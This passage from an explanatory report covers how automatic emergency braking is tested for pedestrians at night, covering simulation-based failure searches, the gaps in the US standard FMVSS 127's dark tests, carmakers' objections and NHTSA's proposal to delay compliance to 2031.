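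| Test images | False detections, without and with the filter | Missed pedestrians, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the developers | 444 → 13 | 173 → 193 |
| Kept for independent testers | 330 → 23 | 210 → 2,972 |

On the developers' own images, the filter seemed to barely affect detection. On the independent set, which contained different simulated people, it made the detector miss 2,762 more images of pedestrians. Of these additional misses, 2,546 were of the only man in the set, a construction worker. His appearance was new to the filter, much as reflective workwear may be new to the systems in ADAC's trials.

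With the filter, SMIRK still met its requirements, missing 3.2 percent of pedestrians within 50 m against a limit of 7 percent. But the limit applied to all pedestrians together, so the filter could work much worse for one kind of person without SMIRK exceeding it. Separate limits for each type of clothing and each light level would make this harder to overlook. They should apply at the same confidence threshold the car will use on the road, since lowering the threshold for the pedestrian tests and raising it for the false-activation tests would make both results look better than a car with one threshold could achieve.

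### Checking whether images mean the same distance

If a car misjudges distances at night, the cause may be noisy images, a model that has to extrapolate, or a real change in the relation between image and distance. The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which it is. A check has three stages:

1. Place the same objects at known distances by day and at night, record images of them, and compare the model's estimates with the true distances.
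2. Repeat the comparison at equal image quality, for example by adding noise to the daytime images and reducing their contrast until they match the night images.
3. Train one copy of the model on daytime labels and another on day and night labels together, then compare their estimates for images that could occur in either condition.

The true distance must come from an instrument that works equally well by day and at night. Cellina and colleagues used satellite positioning with a correction signal, after finding it more accurate than a roof-mounted kit that included lidar.

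At the first stage, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. For example, the estimates for an obstacle 40 m away might average 40 m by day and 44 m at night. Noise alone should mostly scatter the estimates without shifting their average, but a model can also respond to poor images by outputting a typical distance, which would shift it. The second stage checks for this with degraded daytime images. If their estimates also average 44 m, poor image quality explains the error. If the average stays at 40 m, something else about the night images is responsible.

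The third stage distinguishes extrapolation from a changed relation between image and distance. A model trained on daytime data estimates 47 m for the earlier image of two red lamps. Adding an equal number of night examples of that image moves the estimate to 44 m, because the lamps belong to the nearer vehicle more often at night. If the relation were the same by day and night, the extra labels would barely change this estimate, even if they greatly improved estimates for images that occur only at night.

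| Finding | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The error also appears in daytime images of equal quality | Night images contain too little information | More light or another sensor |
| The error remains at equal quality, but night labels don't change estimates for shared images | The model is extrapolating | More labelled night images |
| Night labels consistently change estimates for shared images | The relation differs | An input that resolves the ambiguity, such as light level or a sequence of frames |

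Two networks trained on the same data differ slightly by chance, so the engineer should train each network several times and look for a change larger than the variation between runs. Shared images may be scarce for unlit roads, and without them this check can't show whether the relation has changed.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can cover far more scenes than a track, without risking injury. Testers can also use it to search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) developed such a search, called falsification, and applied it to a simulated braking system. In this system, radar measured distances up to 30 m, and beyond that a neural network had to recognise the car ahead from an image.

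The researchers first simulated the system with a perfect image classifier and then with one that was always wrong. Where both versions avoided a collision, or neither did, the classifier made no difference. This left a much smaller set of speeds and distances in which a wrong classification could cause a crash. They then generated road images that varied in the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture.

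The same misclassification can be harmless or cause a collision, depending on speed and distance. The classifier AlexNet failed to recognise a car near the middle of the road in a dim image. At 25 mph (40 km/h), this mistake led to a collision when the initial distance was 40 m, but the system avoided one when it was 45 m. In another case, shifting the car ahead sideways allowed AlexNet to recognise it and the system to stop. A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated mistake at less than 5 m, but it had no effect because the braking system relied on radar at that range.

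Dreossi and colleagues found further collisions in a second simulator, where a small network trained on road images had to recognise cows. The network was 95 percent accurate on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the search produced led to a crash. Neither experiment simulated night, which changes more than the brightness of an image.

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, searched for failures in an industrial pedestrian AEB system. Each simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, and the fixed settings, such as road shape and weather, had 11,242 combinations. Simulating each combination once would take more than nine days, even without varying the pedestrian's path or the speed of the pedestrian or car.

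Their evolutionary algorithm creates new scenarios by combining and slightly altering the most dangerous ones. It then uses a decision tree to identify the conditions that dangerous scenarios share, and searches there more intensively. An early tree covered 1,200 simulations, of which 21 percent were critical. The share was 69 percent among simulations in which a pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more, within a certain range of directions, on a bend with a radius of 10 to 40 m. The algorithm found 78 percent more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary evolutionary search. Because the algorithm concentrates on dangerous scenarios, these percentages aren't estimates of how often the system would fail on the road.

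The search covered rain, snow, fog and visibility but not ambient light. Its definition of a critical scenario would also need to change for night tests. A scenario counted as critical only if the system was more than 50 percent certain that it had detected a pedestrian and the car still hit them at over 30 km/h. A collision with a pedestrian whom the camera never recognised in the dark would not have counted.

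A cheaper alternative is to test on generated images. Borg and colleagues describe two earlier tools for testing driving networks: DeepTest, which transforms existing images, and DeepRoad, which uses a generative network to make realistic new ones. Both check whether the network's outputs stay consistent between the original and generated images. For braking, the test would check that an obstacle's estimated distance stays the same when only the lighting changes, which requires no new labels. But if the generator also moves the obstacle slightly, the estimate should change, so an apparent perception failure may be caused by the generator.

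### Can simulated darkness stand in for the real thing?

*ICanC* (2025) created a dark scene in the CARLA simulator by setting the clock to midnight and switching off every street lamp. That is easy, but reproducing what a particular camera records in such a scene is much harder, because the image depends on photon noise, exposure, lens flare and how each fabric reflects a headlamp beam. A simulator that gets these wrong may be least reliable where the shift is greatest.

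*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't happen on the road, from false confidence, which occurs when a simulator doesn't expose real failures because its conditions are too easy. It also cites evidence that failures may transfer only partly to physical vehicles and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Only 61 of the studies used more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes, and even those don't establish which differences between simulation and reality change whether a system passes a test.

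Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. For night braking, simulation therefore gives better evidence about whether a car can stop after recognising a pedestrian at 25 m than about whether it will recognise the pedestrian at that distance.

Simulation is usually defended as a way to find candidates for track tests, which deals well with false alarms but not with false confidence. If the simulated car misses a child in reflective clothing under oncoming headlamps, a tester can stage that scene in an evening, and a false alarm wastes only a few runs. But a scene that the simulated car passes never becomes a candidate, so the track tests can't show whether the real car would fail it.

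One precaution against that risk is to compare simulated darkness with real darkness before relying on the simulator. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for artificial rain, to determine whether the gap from real rain is measurable and whether it affects the conclusions of a perception test. For night, engineers could measure the light falling on a real dummy and the noise in the camera's images, reproduce both in the simulator, and check whether detection declines with distance as it does in the real test.

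The other precaution is to run a random sample of the scenes that the simulated car passed on the track too. If the real car fails in 3 of 20, it would fail in an estimated 15 percent of all the scenes that the simulated car passed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 percent.

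## What do official tests require in the dark, and what do they leave out?

The United States has adopted a standard that will require new cars to avoid an adult mannequin in near-total darkness at up to 65 km/h. The standard's dark tests don't include children, reflective clothing, street lighting or wet roads, and its tests for false activation all take place in daylight. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031.

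### What the American standard requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) applies to new vehicles that weigh up to 4,536 kg fully loaded. The government's online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires pedestrian AEB to operate on the road at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must also warn the driver and then brake without touching the pedestrian mannequin.

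These are the track tests with pedestrians. The last column gives the braking distance required from the top test speed, using the delay and deceleration assumed earlier.

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Lighting | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, to the middle of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | Daylight, low beams, high beams | 22 m |
| Adult crossing from the right, to the near side of the path | 10–60 km/h | Daylight | 22 m |
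| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | Daylight | 22 m |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight | 16 m |
| Adult standing in the road, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight, low beams, high beams | 19 m |
| Adult walking ahead of the car, in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Daylight, low beams, high beams | 22 m |

In the dark tests, light from sources other than the car can't exceed 0.2 lux at the track, a hundredth of the level US guidance recommends for crosswalks. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux. The low-beam and high-beam tests are separate, so a good result on high beams can't make up for a collision on low beams.

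The crossing test is harder than a distance of 22 m suggests. The mannequin walks at 5 km/h and reaches the middle of the car's path just as the car would hit it if it did not brake. To stop from 60 km/h, the car has to recognise the mannequin about 1.3 seconds earlier, when the mannequin is still 1.9 m from the middle of the path, or about a metre from the side of a car 1.8 m wide. The system therefore has to predict that a person beside its path is about to enter it, even though most people on the pavement of a real street stay there.

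Carmakers asked for several attempts at each test, for example a pass for five successes in seven runs. They pointed out that the ordinary US brake standard allows repeated runs for some requirements. NHTSA (2024) refused, so a single contact fails the test.

That decision makes a large difference to an unreliable car. Suppose a car hits the mannequin in one run out of ten in each of the six dark tests (three scenarios, each with two beam settings). It would have a 53 percent chance of passing all six tests if each were run once, and an 86 percent chance if it needed only five successes in seven runs of each.

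Two more tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches in roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

Both of these tests take place in daylight, and neither includes a pedestrian. A carmaker could do better in the dark pedestrian tests by lowering its detector's confidence threshold at night, and no test in the standard would measure the extra false activations.

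The standard requires pedestrian AEB to operate in the dark as well as by day, so switching it off at night isn't allowed. If the system reduces its own performance below the required level, it must alert the driver with a warning light. A runtime monitor can therefore add information, but the car must still brake.

### Night scenes without a test

The factors listed in the previous section give 768 combinations in darkness. The dark tests cover four of them: an adult in one standard outfit, on a dry, unlit road without glare, at 40 or 60 km/h, with low or high beams. These four are about half a percent of the combinations but may cover a larger share of night driving, because some combinations are far more common than others and an adult on a dry, unlit road is not unusual, though several of the missing combinations also matter.

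A separate regulation specifies the mannequins, and their clothing does not vary between tests, so a car can comply even if it has the weakness ADAC found with reflective workwear. The child mannequin appears only in daylight tests. So does the adult mannequin that crosses from the left, although low beams in countries that drive on the right throw less light to that side to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers.

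The tests leave a bigger gap at high speeds. The dark tests never require a stopping distance of more than about 22 m, so a system that recognises pedestrians from 25 m could pass all of them and still be unable to stop in time from 80 km/h. The standard has no pedestrian requirement from 73 km/h upwards, and Cicchino found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on roads with limits of 80 km/h or more. FMVSS 127 could therefore come fully into force and do little for pedestrians on fast, unlit country roads, except where drivers are going slowly.

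The tests also omit light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, which include street lighting and much of dusk. This omission is less serious, since Cicchino's results for lit roads were about as good as those for daylight. The lack of surrounding objects may matter more. Apart from the parked cars in the child test, the tests allow no other object within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path, where a real street has signs, bins and shop windows. A detector that finds a lone person against a black background may do worse when the person stands in front of a row of lights.

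The tests with a vehicle ahead also take place only in daylight. According to NHTSA, about 51 percent of fatal rear-end crashes involving light vehicles happen in daylight, so nearly half happen outside it. Lit tail lamps make a car easy to detect at night, but its distance is hard to judge from them, and a broken-down car may have no lights on. The standard requires AEB to operate for vehicles in the dark, but it includes no test of whether the car then avoids the collision.

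### Ratings, rules abroad and engineering standards

Rating programmes can fill some of these gaps, but a car with a poor rating can still be sold. IIHS and Euro NCAP both test braking for pedestrians at night. In late 2024 NHTSA added pedestrian AEB to its rating programme, the New Car Assessment Program, starting with model year 2026, but it then postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

NHTSA had already explained in the 2024 rule why it did not want to rely on ratings. Only about 70 percent of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view equipment while these were in the rating programme but not yet compulsory. Pedestrian AEB may spread even more slowly because it protects people outside the car.

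Other countries' laws have generally been less strict about darkness. UN Regulation 152, which governs AEB in many countries outside the United States, required a pedestrian test only in daylight when it took effect in 2020. This is part of the background to a complaint from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and other carmakers. In a letter to Donald Trump, which it published in part, the Alliance (2024) objected that the American rule was inconsistent with regulation elsewhere.

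Two international engineering standards deal with how companies develop a system. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera and a working network together miss a pedestrian. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they haven't yet thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Darkness is an obvious condition to start with, but a team could easily overlook reflective trousers until somebody tested them.

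ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, with particular attention to data. Under it, developers specify what the training and test data must contain, then check the data against the conditions in which the car will drive. A company that did this honestly would notice a shortage of night images long before track testing. Neither standard sets a minimum share of night images or a minimum detection distance, so two companies could follow both and still produce cars that perform very differently in the dark.

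A track test shows whether a car stops, and training documents can describe every night image used to train its model, so each provides evidence that the other lacks. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA considered process documents as an alternative to the false-activation tests but kept the tests.

### Can carmakers meet the standard?

American safety standards must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Most of the argument about FMVSS 127 is over whether it is practicable. NHTSA's main evidence is its 2023 testing, in which one car avoided the mannequin in every pedestrian test. The manufacturer hadn't designed that car to meet the standard, and it cost less than the average new car.

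The Alliance replied that one car's success doesn't show that the whole industry can comply, and that even this car made contact in some runs of the hardest test. But those contacts were with a braking vehicle ahead, at about 5 km/h or less, so they are not evidence that pedestrian tests in the dark are impossible to pass.

Most cars were far behind the best car. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) cites an IIHS test of 2023 models in which only 11 percent of pedestrian systems avoided the mannequin in every condition. The best car shows that the task is possible with ordinary sensors, but the low pass rate shows that many other models would need new software or hardware. NHTSA also argued that the law lets it set standards that force companies to develop technology, even if no car on sale already meets every requirement.

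Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a compromise that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which would have given cars little extra room to brake. A car braking at 8 m/s² that hits the mannequin at 10 km/h would have needed only another 0.5 m to stop. At 60 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.03 seconds, less than the time between two images from a camera that takes 20 a second. In AAA's tests, the Honda Accord's average warning distance was 8.5 m shorter at night than by day, so an extra half metre would have made up little of the difference.

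NHTSA estimated that a pedestrian hit at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75 percent chance of a minor injury and a 1 percent chance of a serious injury or worse. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact in the test would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death each year. Since the allowance would make the test only slightly easier, there was little reason to accept the added harm.

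### The argument about unexpected braking

Carmakers also object that a car required to avoid every contact will brake earlier, and sometimes when it shouldn't. In its letter to Trump, the Alliance predicted "aggressive and unpredictable braking". It also gave NHTSA a simulation of the child test in which the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, too fast for a human driver behind to match. Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians often change course to avoid a collision themselves, in which case the car would have stopped unnecessarily.

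NHTSA called these arguments largely speculative because the carmakers had no data on how much more often false activations would occur. But NHTSA had no such data either, and its analysis assumed that false activations would remain as common as they are in current cars. It argued that, with estimated benefits 17 to 21 times the costs, some extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

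The carmakers are right that the requirements raise the risk of unnecessary braking, at least for a given perception model. A system that has to brake for someone still a metre outside its path will sometimes brake when it shouldn't, and will do so more often if it also has to act on the weak detections typical of night. A better model can reduce both unnecessary and missed braking, and NHTSA expects the standard to bring about this improvement. Nobody has published the figures needed to predict whether the requirements or the better models will have the larger effect.

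NHTSA plans to handle false activation through its power to investigate defects, and carmakers have recalled cars for this fault before. Investigators can consider the details of particular cases, which suits a problem that takes many forms. But they need incidents to investigate, so some drivers have to experience it first.

In its November 2024 decisions, the agency left the dark tests unchanged. It clarified the rules for the warning signals, corrected a version of the child test that was unintentionally strict for very narrow cars, and dropped the word "imminent" from the performance test with a vehicle ahead. It refused requests for lower test speeds and a manual off switch.

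In January 2025 the Alliance sued, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology", as the insurance news site Carrier Management (2025) reported. The quoted objection was to the requirement to stop for vehicles ahead from up to 100 km/h, which is tested in daylight. William Wallace, director of safety advocacy at Consumer Reports, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in the group's *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*. Also in January, NHTSA delayed the effective date of its November changes, but the 2029 deadline for carmakers did not change.

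### The proposal to wait until 2031

NHTSA has proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026, describes a proposal, although its headline sounds like a final decision. Perez (2026) also reported it as a proposal in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the old dates remain the law until NHTSA adopts new ones.

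NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the reason is that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". According to the announcement, preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars for the rating programme showed that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, test speeds or light levels, so outsiders can't tell whether most cars narrowly missed the standard or a few failed badly, which would support very different deadlines.

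Two years earlier, the same agency had cited rapid improvement as a reason to keep the 2029 date. According to IIHS, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models. Those tests involved vehicles, so they weren't much of a guide to how well cars avoid pedestrians in the dark. AAA's results are more relevant and give some support to both positions. The cars improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, but they still hit the dummy at only 40 km/h in many of the night runs.

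Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the proposal an unnecessary delay. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The 90 percent figure is limited evidence, because a car with AEB may not pass the rule's tests. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking, while delaying this rule.

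In 2024, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. If the same benefits arrive two years later, a rough estimate of the total loss is 2 × 362 = 724 lives, plus about 49,000 injuries that the rule would have prevented or reduced, spread over the many years it takes for new cars to replace old ones.

This figure covers all crashes the rule addresses, by day as well as at night. It depends on the assumptions that all carmakers could comply by 2029 and that they would make no voluntary improvements before 2031. The true loss is smaller to the extent that either assumption is wrong. The calculation also leaves out any harm from false activation in rushed systems. Neither side had data on that risk in 2024, and NHTSA is now asking for it.

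The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a system can detect its own malfunctions. NHTSA is seeking comments on practicability and unexpected braking as well as on the date, so the requirements could also change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has already asked NHTSA not to weaken them.

### Designing for the test

Once a standard exists, carmakers will collect images of its mannequin. They can film it on an unlit track, with low and high beams, at every speed in the table, and add the footage to their training data. This largely removes the day-to-night shift for that mannequin, but the shift may remain for people who look different from it.

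Designing for the test doesn't require cheating. An engineer who adds night images to make a car safer and one who adds them to pass the test may do much the same thing, except that the first needs more varied images, which a fixed test doesn't reward. Kidd and Spivey's warning about designing for the mannequin applies more strongly to a legal requirement than to a rating, because a company that fails the requirement can't sell the car.

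A pass also doesn't show how much distance a car had to spare. NHTSA could publish the distance at which each car warned or began to brake, as AAA does, without changing the requirement.

Fixed tests still have advantages. A carmaker needs to know in advance whether its car complies, and a regulator needs to be able to prove in court that it doesn't. If testers could pick any pedestrian in any clothes, carmakers could dispute any failure by arguing that the scene was unfair. Repeatable tests also make it possible to measure progress. AAA could compare cars from 2019 and 2025 only because it repeated the same crossing.

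FMVSS 127 already gets some variety without losing objectivity by letting NHTSA choose any speed within a range, any phase of the moon and any lane markings that fit the description, so a carmaker can't prepare for 40 km/h alone. The agency could do the same with clothing by publishing 20 outfits, including reflective workwear and a child's school bag, and letting the tester choose among them. Running every outfit through all six dark tests would take 120 runs, but the tester would need only a few of them, because the carmaker wouldn't know which ones to expect.
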